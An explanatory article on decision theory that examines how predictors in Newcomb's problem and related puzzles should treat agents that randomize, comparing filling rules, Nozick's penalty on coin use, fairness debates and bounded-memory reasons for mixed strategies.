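# How Predictors and Decision Rules Should Treat Agents That Randomize

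## What can a predictor know about an agent that may flip a coin?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring. Many of its best-known problems include a predictor, such as a person or a machine, that forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent acts. The agent could pick an action directly, as most discussions assume, or it could toss a coin or run a random number generator and do whatever comes out. The consequences of randomizing depend on how much of this process the predictor can foresee.

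### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the closed box alone or both boxes. Some time earlier a reliable predictor forecast the choice. If it expected the agent to take only the closed box, it put the million inside; if it expected the agent to take both, it left the closed box empty. The agent knows all of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out the payoffs as follows:

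| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two theories of rational choice disagree about this table. Both rank actions by expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They differ over which probabilities to use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses probabilities conditional on the action, so the agent's choice counts as evidence about what the predictor did. Suppose the predictor is right nine times in ten, whichever choice the agent makes. Taking one box then has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000, or $900,000. Taking both has an expected value of 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000, or $101,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, as it does for any accuracy above 50.05 per cent.

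Causal decision theory (CDT) holds fixed whatever the agent's action cannot affect. The closed box already contains the million or is empty, and the agent's choice cannot change that. If the agent thinks the box is full with probability *q*, taking only that box has an expected value of $1,000,000*q*, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000*q* + $1,000. The second value is larger for every *q*, so CDT recommends taking both boxes.

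The main complaint against CDT is that people who take one box end up richer. Its defenders reply that the problem rewards irrationality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can also accept that a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should develop a disposition to take one box, but still hold that taking both is the rational act once the contents of the boxes are fixed.

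Neal (2026) notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that the dispute over whether to take one box or both is still open after fifty-seven years. Neal's answer depends on how the predictor works. Neal recommends taking both boxes if the predictor is moderately accurate and relies on statistical patterns in human behaviour. But Neal argues that a predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts to be nearly perfect. The agent then could not tell whether it was the real chooser or the simulated one, whose choice determines whether the opaque box is filled, so even CDT would favour taking one box.

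One of Neal's conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem is that nothing the agent knows while deliberating should change its estimate of the predictor's accuracy, given the action it takes. An agent that has decided to obey a coin toss knows something that should change this estimate. If the predictor could not foresee the toss, its prediction carries no information about which action the coin will select, however accurate the predictor has been with other people.

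### Policies and mixed strategies

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing, written as a probability for each available action. A deterministic policy gives one action probability 1, while a mixed strategy gives more than one action a positive probability. For example, "take one box if the coin lands heads, otherwise take both" gives each action a probability of one half. The ex ante optimal policy is the one with the highest expected payoff when judged before the predictor acts.

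Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, restate Newcomb's problem in these terms. In their version the predictor fills the closed box with a probability equal to the agent's own probability of taking one box. Call that probability *p*. With the usual dollar amounts in place of their smaller numbers, the agent's expected payoff is

$1,000,000*p* + $1,000(1 − *p*).

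The first term is the average content of the closed box, which the agent takes in either case, and the second is the average gain from the clear box. The sum rises steadily from $1,000 at *p* = 0 to $1,000,000 at *p* = 1, so the ex ante optimal policy is to take one box for certain. Yet under any fixed policy, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking one, so the best policy requires the action that looks worse at the moment of choice.

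In Newcomb's problem the best policy is deterministic, but in some other problems with a predictor the agent does better by randomizing. One example is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in the 1970s. Death will visit one of two cities tomorrow and has already chosen the one where he expects the agent to be. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. If its policy is deterministic, Death predicts the city and the agent dies. If instead the agent stays with probability *p*, and Death, who knows the policy but not the result of the draw, picks Damascus with the same probability, the agent survives when the two draws differ. This happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which has a maximum of one half at *p* = 1/2. Bell and colleagues point out that this even mix is the only optimal policy. In an ordinary decision process, where results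 depend only on the agent's situation and action, at least one deterministic policy is always optimal.

### Random and pseudorandom sources

An agent needs a source of randomness to follow a mixed strategy. An unpredictable random source is a device whose result a given predictor cannot guess better than chance. The definition is relative to a predictor because one predictor may be able to foresee results that another cannot.

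The computer scientist Oded Goldreich illustrates this in *Pseudorandom Generators* (2008) with four variants of a game in which Alice flips a fair coin and Bob guesses how it will land. In the first, Bob must guess before the flip, and he is right half the time. In the second, he may guess while the coin is in the air. Its motion already determines the result, but he cannot measure the motion, so he does no better. In the third, he has precise instruments, but they do not help because he cannot work through their readings before the coin lands. In the fourth, the instruments feed a computer fast enough to solve the equations of motion, and he could improve his guesses substantially. The variants use the same coin but give Bob different information and computing power.

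Programs often take their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer sequence. Under Goldreich's strict definition, a sequence is pseudorandom if no efficient procedure can tell it apart from a truly random one. Efficient means that the procedure's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. General-purpose generators that meet this definition exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The guarantee covers only observers who lack the seed, since anyone who has both the seed and the code can run the generator and obtain every number in advance.

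Many generators in everyday use fall well short of the strict standard, and their output can sometimes be reconstructed decades later. In 2000 the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, the mathematical objects behind a widely used kind of digital signature. Their construction started from long numbers that the National Security Agency had supplied without explanation. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reported that the numbers came from timestamps, not from an agency employee's joke sentence, as the most popular story held. Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the solution, rebuilt the procedure and confirmed it. His *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) explains that someone had started a common generator called drand48 from the computer's clock in 1997–98, drawn numbers from it byte by byte, and tried each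 run of 20 bytes until one produced a valid curve.

For more than twenty years those numbers had looked arbitrary to everyone who studied them. But two years contain only about 63 million seconds, so once somebody had guessed the generator, a computer could try each second as a seed. This search would have failed against a strong generator with a long, secret seed. The recovery is not quite complete, because the procedure yields roughly twice as many valid numbers as NIST published, and Valsorda found no rule that explains the selection. An observer in 1997 with the code and the clock time could have listed the candidates, but might still have had to guess which of them would end up in the standard.

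A physical coin and a generator also differ in timing. A predictor in a Newcomb-like problem has to commit to a prediction before the agent chooses. If the agent tosses a real coin after that, the predictor is in the same position as Bob guessing before the flip, and it can do better than chance only by forecasting the toss itself. A program that already holds its seed has in effect tossed its coin beforehand, so a predictor that obtains the seed can compute the result.

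### Actions, probabilities and the use of a device

There are three different things that a predictor might forecast about an agent that can randomize:

- the action the agent will take, including how any random device will come out;
- the agent's policy, that is, the probability of each action, without the result of the draw;
- whether the agent will consult a random device at all.

A predictor with the first ability is a predictor of outcomes, and one with the second is a predictor of probabilities. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies the difference in games where one player, Alice, can pay to analyse a robot that acts for the other player, Bob. In its rock-paper-scissors example, Bob's robot uses an internal random number generator to play each move with probability 1/3. If Alice can foresee the robot's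 exact move, she wins every round. If she can learn only its probabilities, the analysis doesn't help her, because she is equally likely to win, lose or draw whatever she plays.

The probabilities are useful whenever they are uneven. If a robot plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, Alice should always play paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. A predictor that knows only the probabilities can therefore exploit an uneven policy, though less thoroughly than one that can predict each outcome.

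The timing of the randomness also matters, because a predictor that examines the agent after the random draw can learn the result. Kovařík and colleagues consider a Bob who owns three robots, each able to play only one move, and sends one at random. His moves are as evenly spread as before, but the draw is over by the time Alice examines the robot, so she can learn exactly what it will play from either kind of analysis.

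Predicting whether an agent will randomize can take much less knowledge than predicting the odds it will use. Someone may know that a friend settles hard decisions by chance without knowing what odds the friend sets. In rock-paper-scissors, a predictor may also foresee that a robot will play rock without knowing whether the robot worked out that move or drew it at random. Knowing only that the robot randomizes would help Alice little, because the robot could be playing all three moves equally often or playing rock 98 per cent of the time. This information matters more when the predictor can respond to randomizing itself. In Nozick's original statement of Newcomb's problem, for example, the predictor leaves the closed box empty if it expects the agent to randomize. Such a rule also needs a definition of randomizing, because a program that calls a pseudorandom generator is as deterministic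 as any other program to a predictor that has the seed.

### Why let the predictor respond to the policy?

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action directly with some fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomize in a way the predictor can't foresee. Bell and colleagues note that an ordinary decision process can represent such a case, because the expected reward then depends only on the action. They let rewards depend on the policy as well, which they consider more realistic for AI. A program can act at least pseudorandomly, which may make its individual actions hard to predict, but someone who knows its source code can predict the probability of each action.

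Computing exact probabilities from source code may not be feasible, but a predictor can estimate them by running the program repeatedly with a fresh seed each time. If the program takes one box with probability 1/2, 100 runs give an estimate with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and 10,000 runs reduce it to 0.5 points. A crude predictor could run the program just once and fill the closed box if that run takes one box. It would then fill the box with probability *p*, as in the formula above.

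When a predictor samples from the agent's policy, a slight change in the policy only slightly changes the odds of any particular set of sample results, so the agent's expected payoff varies continuously with its policy. Bell and colleagues show that an optimal policy then always exists. There may be no optimal policy against a predictor that reads the probabilities exactly and changes its behaviour at a sharp threshold, because the agent may keep gaining as it approaches the threshold but lose everything on reaching it.

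Their main example is human drivers who know that a type of self-driving car rarely takes risks. These drivers may cut in front of the car or refuse it right of way, and some have reportedly done so. They respond to how such cars generally behave and don't need to forecast what one car will do at one junction. Suppose a developer tested careful driving by having a car switch at random between careful and aggressive days, with nobody else on the road aware of the schedule. Careful days would probably have fewer accidents and somewhat longer journeys. But once the cars became known for their caution, journeys would take much longer and some of the safety benefit would disappear, which the test would not measure.

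Kovařík and colleagues reach a similar view from game theory. Earlier work on simulation assumed that one player could predict an AI's action perfectly, but they consider this often unrealistic, partly because the AI may have access to randomness that the simulator cannot predict. How well the assumption fits a system depends on the predictor. A rival who has the code but not the seed can learn only the probability of each action, but a developer who records the seed and can rerun the program under the same conditions can predict the action itself.

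## Can a coin beat the predictor in Newcomb's problem, and may the predictor punish its use?

Whether a coin helps in Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor turns a probability into a full or an empty box. Suppose the agent takes one box with probability *p*, using an unpredictable random source, and the predictor knows *p* but not how the draw will come out. If the predictor fills the closed box with probability *F*, the agent's expected payoff is

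$1,000,000*F* + $1,000(1 − *p*).

Lowering *p* by one percentage point earns the agent $10 from the clear box, but each percentage point that *F* falls as a result costs it $10,000. Randomizing can therefore pay only if lowering *p* barely lowers *F*. The usual story leaves open whether this can happen, because it only covers a predictor that expects one definite action.

### Three filling rules

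The predictor might fill the box with probability *p*, fill it whenever one-boxing is more likely than two-boxing, or follow Nozick and leave the box empty if it expects the agent to randomize. The table gives the agent's expected payoff under each rule, counting any *p* strictly between 0 and 1 as randomizing.

| Probability of taking one box | Fill with probability *p* | Fill if *p* exceeds 1/2 | Leave empty if the agent randomizes |
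|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,500 | $500 | $500 |
| 0.51 | $510,490 | $1,000,490 | $490 |
| 0.75 | $750,250 | $1,000,250 | $250 |
| 0.99 | $990,010 | $1,000,010 | $10 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Bell and colleagues use the proportional rule, shown in the first column of payoffs, under which *p* = 1 is best. Flipping a fair coin earns $500,500, halfway between always taking two boxes and always taking one. Neal credits the rule to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and observes that EDT and CDT still disagree under it, since EDT recommends *p* = 1 and CDT recommends *p* = 0.

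Under the proportional rule, the predictor and the agent in effect make separate draws, so if the agent flips a fair coin, the prediction matches the action only half the time. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, nevertheless call such a predictor perfect because it predicts one-boxing at exactly the rate at which the agent one-boxes. In their simulations, with $1 in the clear box and $10 at stake in the closed one, an agent that compared whole policies chose to take one box every time against this predictor.

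A predictor of outcomes, which foresees how the coin will land, produces the same average payoffs as the proportional rule. The agent gets $1,000,000 whenever the coin selects one box and $1,000 whenever it selects both. Only the spread of payoffs differs, because under the proportional rule an agent with a fair coin will sometimes get nothing and sometimes $1,001,000, and a predictor of outcomes rules out both results.

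Under the majority rule, in the middle column, the box is full whenever *p* is above 1/2, so the agent gains by taking both boxes more often as long as *p* stays above that threshold. The payoff approaches $1,000,500 as *p* falls towards 1/2, but no policy reaches it, because at exactly 1/2 the box is empty and the payoff drops to $500. There is no best policy only because the predictor leaves the box empty in a tie. If it filled the box at exactly 1/2 as well, a fair coin would be the best policy and would earn $1,000,500.

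A predictor that estimates *p* from simulations falls between the proportional rule and the majority rule. Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, defends one-boxing with the same simulation argument as Neal, and assumes that the simulated double says and does whatever the original does. If the original and the double each toss their own unpredictable coin, their choices can differ. A predictor that runs only one simulation follows the proportional rule.

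Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations of the agent and goes with the majority. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, the box is full with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, the chance that at least two of the three simulations take one box. The agent's expected payoff peaks at *p* ≈ 0.99983, where it exceeds a million dollars by eight cents. A little randomizing can therefore be the best policy even when the predictor uses no sharp threshold for *p*.

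A participant who is unsure whether it is the real chooser or one of the three simulations can derive the same value of *p*. With probability 1/4 it is real, and taking one box costs it $1,000. With probability 3/4 it is simulated, and its choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree. They disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and taking one box then gains the real participant $1,000,000. The expected cost and benefit are equal when *p*(1 − *p*) = 1/6000, which gives Neal's figure.

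More simulations bring the predictor closer to the majority rule and make dice more profitable. With 101 runs, an agent at *p* = 0.75 would find the box empty only about three times in a hundred million. That risk costs it about three cents on average, while the clear box adds an average of $250. Going close to the threshold is much riskier. At *p* = 0.51, even a predictor that takes the majority of 10,000 runs would see mostly two-boxing about 2 per cent of the time, and the agent would lose more than $20,000 on average to gain $490.

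### The "Cheating Omega" argument

The online essay *Cheating Omega* presents randomizing as a way to outwit the predictor, which it calls Omega. The chooser commits in advance to flip two quantum coins after Omega has set out the boxes, and to take both boxes only if both coins land tails. Omega cannot know how the coins will land, but it can work out that the chooser has a 75 per cent chance of one-boxing. The essay concludes that Omega must predict one-boxing, just as somebody guessing draws from an urn with three purple sweets for every yellow one does best to guess purple every time. The opaque box is therefore full however the coins land, and the chooser earns $1,000,250 on average.

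The essay extends the argument to imperfect predictors. If Omega reverses its prediction at random 1 per cent of the time, flipping the two coins earns $990,250 on average and certain one-boxing earns $990,000. If it reverses 49.9 per cent of its predictions, the coins earn $501,250, one-boxing $501,000 and two-boxing $500,000. The advantage over one-boxing is $250 in both cases and would approach $500 as the probability of two-boxing approached one half. The essay concludes from this that, "given quantum dice, Newcomb's problem is not Newcomblike".

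Part of the essay's case rests on an arithmetic error. When Omega predicts no better than chance, the essay values two-boxing at $500,500, a gain of $500 over one-boxing, which is also the most that dice can add. But the closed box is full half the time, so two-boxing earns 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000, or $501,000. That is $1,000 more than one-boxing, as it always is when the prediction carries no information. Dice do add up to $500 to the value of one-boxing at every level of accuracy, as long as Omega starts from the likelier action, but they do not remove the difference between good and useless predictors. Once Omega's accuracy on a definite choice falls below about 50.025 per cent, plain two-boxing beats every mixture.

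Using coins also doesn't settle the dispute between the decision theories. Suppose the coins have landed on a result that means taking one box. The contents of the closed box are already fixed, and taking both boxes would bring $1,000 more, so CDT recommends ignoring the coins. But an agent that predictably ignores them has a *p* of 0, and Omega leaves the closed box empty. An agent can get the extra $250 only if it will follow the coins in the three cases out of four where CDT advises against it.

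EDT also has trouble here. Neal imagines that half of all participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and that the predictor can tell the two groups apart and predicts the likelier action. It is right 80 per cent of the time overall. But a participant who has settled on 0.8 can deduce that the closed box is full, so the prediction will be right if the coin selects one box and wrong if it selects both. Once the contents are known, taking one box is no longer evidence of a million dollars, and an evidential reasoner also has reason to override the coin. The chooser in *Cheating Omega* avoids this problem by committing beforehand. The argument therefore shows that a committed agent could earn slightly more than an agent certain to take one box, but it is far from resolving the puzzle.

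Even that gain depends on the majority rule. The urn comparison gives a good reason for the rule if Omega cares only about being right as often as possible. At *p* = 0.75, the majority rule makes Omega correct 75 per cent of the time, while the proportional rule makes it correct 62.5 per cent. But accuracy against dice need not be Omega's only aim in Newcomb's problem. The essay raises the question of whether Omega should lean towards predicting two boxes in order to discourage the use of dice, even if that makes its predictions somewhat less accurate.

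One commenter on the essay proposed that Omega remove a share of the million equal to the probability of two-boxing. The reply was that this changes the game, because Omega may only fill the box or leave it empty. The proportional rule meets that condition and gives the same expected payoff, because Omega tosses its own biased coin beforehand to decide whether to fill the box. Neal treats a predictor's freedom to randomize as uncontroversial. The essay's argument therefore fails against a predictor that satisfies every explicit term of the deal.

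A chooser would have to be very confident that Omega uses the majority rule before trying the trick. Compared with one-boxing for certain, each percentage point of probability given to two-boxing raises the expected payoff by $10 under the majority rule, but lowers it by $9,990 if Omega fills the box proportionally or foresees the coins. The trick therefore beats certain one-boxing on average only if the chance of facing one of the latter two predictors is below one in a thousand, and this limit is the same for every mixture that one-boxes with probability above one half.

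In a common version of the story, Omega has predicted 67 choices without an error. If all 67 choosers had used the two-coin method and Omega could not foresee the coins, the chance of such a record would be about four in a billion. The record fits much better with choosers who rarely randomized, or with an Omega that can foresee the results. A chooser who cannot tell these explanations apart has little reason for the 99.9 per cent confidence that the trick requires.

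### Nozick's footnote

Nozick stated his rule about coins in the first note to his 1969 paper. It applies only to conscious randomizing, and his examples are flipping a coin and basing the choice on the colour of the next object one sees.

With the note, the agent again has two serious options. It can take one box for certain and expect $1 million, or take both for certain and expect $1,000. Every mixture is worth less than either. The note also lets us keep assuming that the predictor is equally reliable whatever the agent knows about itself, because an agent with no reason to use a coin will not learn from its own policy that the box is full.

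Neal finds the penalty for randomizing unmotivated. Neal suggests that people would think it odd if the predictor withheld the million from anyone whose deliberation involved logarithms, and randomizing is a common strategy in games. The comparison shows that the story gives the predictor no reason for the penalty, but a theorist may still use the penalty to set coins aside and study the conflict between EDT and CDT alone. Neal also thinks that most discussions can ignore randomizing, because the standard arguments favour one definite action.

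Stating the rule in terms of probabilities creates a more serious difficulty. A commenter on *Cheating Omega* suggested that Omega leave the box empty unless the agent takes one box with probability 1. An agent that intends to take one box but slips once in a million tries has a *p* of 0.999999, so Omega leaves its box empty and its expected payoff is a tenth of a cent. The payoff jumps from almost nothing to a million dollars at *p* = 1.

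Other commenters replied that no agent can reach that point, because it might die before deciding or an outside force might alter its choice. Even an agent that can read its own source code cannot rule this out. If they are right, the best remaining policy is to take both boxes as reliably as possible and collect almost $1,000. A rule designed to favour one-boxing would then favour two-boxing for any agent with even a slight flaw.

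Nozick's own wording avoids this result, because a slip of the hand is not conscious randomizing. But it treats agents with equal action probabilities differently. Suppose one agent draws a number between one and a million and takes both boxes if it draws seven. Another decides to take one box, but takes both by a slip of the hand equally often. Both have a *p* of 0.999999. Under Nozick's rule, the first gets an empty box and the second a full one, so *p* is no longer enough to determine an agent's payoff.

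Nozick's rule also covers devices that could never fool the predictor. Suppose an agent chooses according to the colour of the next object it sees. A predictor that knows this colour in advance could predict the action, but under the rule it still withholds the million.

### Penalties that grow gradually

A predictor can discourage agents from using dice without punishing slips so severely. The next table shows what several rules pay an agent that uses two coins and an agent that slips once in a million times. Each rule pays $1,000,000 to an agent that is certain to take one box.

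| Rule for the closed box | Two coins (*p* = 0.75) | Rare slip (*p* = 0.999999) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty unless *p* = 1 | $250 | $0.001 |
| Full if *p* exceeds 0.9995 | $250 | $1,000,000.001 |
| Full if 100 sample runs all take one box | $250 | about $999,900 |
| Full with probability *p* | $750,250 | about $999,999 |
| Full if *p* exceeds 1/2, less a small deduction | $999,750 | $999,999.999 |

In the discussion of *Cheating Omega*, a commenter proposed the threshold of 0.9995 to address the worry about slips. It allows for rare accidents and limits the profit from dice to 50 cents, but the sudden drop still occurs at the new threshold. An agent that slips once in a thousand tries falls below it and can expect one dollar.

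Sampling removes the drop and makes the payoff change continuously with *p*. If the predictor runs the agent 100 times and fills the box only when every run takes one box, the box is full with probability *p*¹⁰⁰. An agent with a fair coin has almost no chance of the million, much as under Nozick's rule. An agent that slips once in a million tries loses about $100 on average. The best policy is to take one box for certain.

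Under the table's last rule, the predictor fills the box whenever one-boxing is more likely than two-boxing, but deducts $2,000 times the probability of two-boxing. Each percentage point of two-boxing then costs the agent $20 and earns it $10. One-boxing with certainty is therefore the best policy, and a one-in-a-million chance of two-boxing has an expected net cost of a tenth of a cent. Any multiplier above $1,000 would also make one-boxing with certainty the best policy, because the clear box adds only $1,000. Withholding the whole million is thus a far larger penalty than the predictor needs to discourage randomizing. However, the smaller deduction requires a predictor that can put an exact sum in the box, which the original story does not allow.

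A penalty's sensitivity to *p* also depends on what the predictor can observe. A predictor that samples 100 runs would catch a one-in-a-million slip in only one examination out of 10,000. It would need about a million runs for a good chance of seeing the slip, and no finite number of clean runs would show that *p* is exactly 1. To apply the strict rule, a predictor would have to analyse the agent's workings and prove that every possible run ends with the agent taking one box.

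### Is it fair to punish randomizing?

Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles, objects that Nozick's clause "violates algorithm-independence", the principle that a decision problem should reward or punish what an agent does, however it decided. The entry suggests letting Omega predict coin flips instead. Omega then predicts outcomes, so *p* = 1 is the best policy and no penalty is necessary.

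*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) considers a seller who puts no money in her boxes if she predicts that the buyer will randomize. In online discussion of the paper, one critic compared this to predicting that an agent will use a particular decision theory and punishing it for that. The critic argued that whoever writes the problem can stipulate that any method wins or loses, so a loss is not evidence of the method's quality. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept the general point, noting that every decision theory does worse than some rival in a problem that simply rewards agents for using the rival. A theory therefore can't be required to earn the most in all circumstances.

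Another participant illustrated the complaint with a mathematics exam in which the examiner gives marks for the written working as well as the answer, and takes marks off for crossings-out. A sensible student will solve the problem on scrap paper or in their head, and then decide what working to show. The working is then part of what the student hands in, and a hidden process has produced it. One can likewise redescribe a penalty on coin-tossing by listing "toss a coin" as one more action with its own payoff. The line between how an agent decides and what it does can therefore depend on the description. The critics see little to learn from these penalties because, after the redescription, the interesting reasoning happens in the hidden process, which the predictor does not judge.

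Oesterheld agreed that it would be unfair to punish an agent for using a given theory, feeling wistful or performing a certain kind of arithmetic, but argued that action probabilities are different because they are behaviour. An agent that may randomize chooses among probability distributions just as an agent without a coin chooses among actions, so a payoff that depends on the distribution depends on what the agent has chosen. Randomness that leaves behaviour unchanged should be exempt, as when an agent picks at random which action to evaluate first but reaches the same decision regardless.

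This reply works for all the rules in the tables above, since they depend only on *p*. It does not fully defend Nozick's wording, which distinguishes an agent that draws a number from one whose hand slips. Oesterheld and Conitzer define their own penalty more carefully. At one point, their seller withholds the money if she predicts that the buyer's choice will depend on the result of the device, so a buyer who tosses a coin for amusement and ignores it would not be penalized.

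They also argue that even if nobody can foresee how a coin will land, the decision to consult it "should be just as predictable as any other (deterministic) decision". An agent may have a perfect random number generator and still follow a predictable rule about when to use it. A predictor could therefore penalize randomization without being able to predict its outcome. This does not settle whether a problem with such a penalty is a good test of a decision theory.

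Defenders of penalties for randomizing appeal to ordinary life. People sometimes foresee that someone will leave a decision to chance, and they may treat that person differently as a result. For example, an onlooker might think less of a manager who chooses between two job applicants by tossing a coin. If such situations arise when the stakes are high, a theory that handles them badly has a real defect, even if the situations seem artificial to a theorist. Critics can accept that the losses are real and still doubt that they show anything general about how to choose well.

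Whether CDT avoids the coin depends on when the predictor imposes the penalty. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a seller who watches the buyer and removes the money after seeing a coin come out. In Newcomb's problem, this would make the toss a cause of the empty box, so CDT would avoid the coin. It would also break the rule that nobody touches the boxes after the prediction. Under Nozick's clause, the box is already empty or full when the agent chooses, so CDT gives the penalty no weight.

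The two camps come closest to agreeing about predictors that sample. The critic who objected to predicting "the agent will randomize" accepted a predictor that samples the agent's choices any finite number of times and acts on the results. Such a predictor can penalize randomizing heavily, as the rule of 100 clean runs shows, but it cannot treat *p* = 1 and *p* = 0.999999 as opposites. Oesterheld would also allow payoffs that jump at an exact probability. Much of the practical disagreement is therefore about sharp jumps, and a theorist can avoid it by choosing a graded penalty. The wider question of where to draw the line between fair and unfair problems remains unsettled, and Vaniver, in a comment on jaek's (2019) essay *Thoughts from a Two Boxer*, listed it among the biggest open questions in decision theory.

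### Good at minds, helpless before dice

Another objection from the online discussion of Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper is that the set-up is inconsistent. Suppose Alice makes her decisions with a quantum random number generator that Omega cannot predict, yet Omega predicts her decisions with 99 per cent accuracy. The objector held that these assumptions cannot both be true, because a predictor cannot be good at forecasting people's choices and useless at forecasting the devices they use to choose.

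The contradiction arises only for some policies. A predictor of probabilities does best by predicting Alice's more likely action, and it is then right with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. It can be 99 per cent accurate about Alice only if she chooses one of the actions at least 99 per cent of the time. Under the majority rule, her dice could then earn her at most $10 more on average than certain one-boxing. To gain nearly $500 on average, as in *Cheating Omega*, she must one-box only slightly more than half the time, so Omega would be right only slightly more than half the time. A version of Newcomb's problem with dice therefore cannot have both the large gain and a highly accurate predictor.

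Neal proposes a weaker condition on the predictor's accuracy when agents can randomize. In the standard problem, the agent must assign the predictor the same accuracy whichever action it considers. Neal requires only that the agent's overall estimate of the accuracy stay the same once it knows its own policy. The participant who takes one box with probability 0.8 meets this condition. That participant knows the prediction will be right if the coin selects one box and wrong otherwise, so the overall estimate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, which matches the stated accuracy. The amended problem is consistent but differs slightly from the one Nozick posed.

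How realistic the combination is depends on what the predictor is and how it works. It is close to normal for software. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) argues that artificial agents can in practice almost always randomize independently of whoever sets their rewards, because an adversary would need more than their source code to predict their choices. It adds that one can imagine situations where an agent lacks this independence.

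The combination is harder to sustain for a predictor that simulates a person in detail. Neal points out that the simulation would have to include the person's surroundings, possibly down to the flight of a coin. Some people might try to randomize in their heads instead, for instance by taking one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. The result is as good as random to someone who has never done the sum, but a predictor that can follow the person's thoughts may know it in advance. *Cheating Omega* similarly concedes that a sufficiently advanced predictor could reproduce computer-generated sequences, so its chooser relies on quantum hardware.

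## When should an expected-utility maximizer randomize?

In ordinary decisions, where nobody forecasts the agent's choice, an agent that maximizes expected utility can never gain by tossing a coin. Suppose it gives each state of the world *s* a probability *P*(*s*), and gets utility *u*(*a*, *s*) if it takes action *a* in that state. The expected utility of an action, EU(*a*), is the sum of *P*(*s*)*u*(*a*, *s*) over all states. If a policy π takes each action with probability π(*a*), then

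EU(π) = Σ π(*a*) EU(*a*), summed over the actions, and so

EU(π) ≤ the largest EU(*a*).

The first line holds because a policy's expected utility is the average of its actions' expected utilities, weighted by the probability that the policy takes each action. The second holds because an average can't exceed the largest value in it. A mixed strategy can equal the best action only if every action it might select ties for best.

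*Why Be Random?* (Icard 2019) discusses a driver who approaches a stop sign at an empty junction. The driver would lose 1.1 units in time and wear by stopping, and 20 units by getting a ticket. The chance that a police officer is watching is 10 per cent, so a driver who ignores the sign loses 2 units on average. A driver who lets a fair coin decide loses 1.55 units on average, which is worse than stopping. Zollman (2020) writes in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that if one option is better, "one should do it more often".

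The proof assumes that an action's utility in a given state is the same whether the agent picked it directly or by randomizing, and that *P*(*s*) doesn't depend on the agent's policy. It also compares policies only by their results, leaving out the effort of finding a good policy and the memory needed to carry it out.

### Too little time or too little memory

Icard argues that an agent can have two good reasons to randomize even when the world does not respond to how the agent chooses. One is lack of time. An agent that has to act now should take the best option it has found so far, even if that option involves randomizing. For example, a footballer about to take a penalty knows that choosing left or right with equal probability will send the ball away from the goalkeeper half the time, whatever the goalkeeper does. With more thought, the footballer might find a definite choice that does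 better, but there is no time.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought randomizing never had a deeper justification than this, because more thinking would always produce a better method that doesn't use chance. Icard's other reason for randomizing, limited memory, is a counterexample because it applies even to an agent that can think for as long as it likes.

Suppose an agent watches repeated tosses of a biased coin that lands tails either 1% or 10% of the time, with both biases initially equally likely. After every toss the agent must guess which kind of coin it is, but its memory has only two states, one for each guess. The best deterministic agent starts by guessing 1% and switches permanently when it first sees tails. After 100 tosses, a 1% coin has a 37% chance of having shown no tails, while a 10% coin has almost certainly shown some, so the agent's guess is correct about 68% of the time.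 This falls to 57% after 200 tosses, and after 500 the agent does barely better than chance.

A little randomness prevents the decline. The improved agent also switches to guessing 10 per cent when it sees tails, but each time it then sees heads, it switches back with a probability of about 3.35 per cent. If the coin is the 1 per cent kind, the agent leaves the correct guess on 1 per cent of tosses and, once it has left, returns on about 3.3 per cent. In the long run it guesses correctly 3.3/(3.3 + 1) of the time, or about 77 per cent, and the same is true for the other coin. Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover proved in the early 1970s that no agent with two memory states can do better.

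The linearity argument does not rule this out. An agent that picked one of the deterministic two-state rules at random and kept it would still perform close to chance after 500 tosses, because each of those rules does. The improved agent instead makes a new random draw after every head. Its random switches partly make up for its inability to count the heads since the last tails.

Forgetfulness has a similar effect in the problem of the absent-minded driver, which Zollman considers perhaps the strongest case for randomizing. The driver should pass one barn and turn at the next, but the barns look identical and the driver can't remember whether he has already passed one. Turning at the second barn is worth 3, turning at the first is worth 0, and never turning is worth 1. Always turning at a barn therefore yields 0 and never turning yields 1, but turning with probability 1/4 at each barn yields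 9/8 on average.

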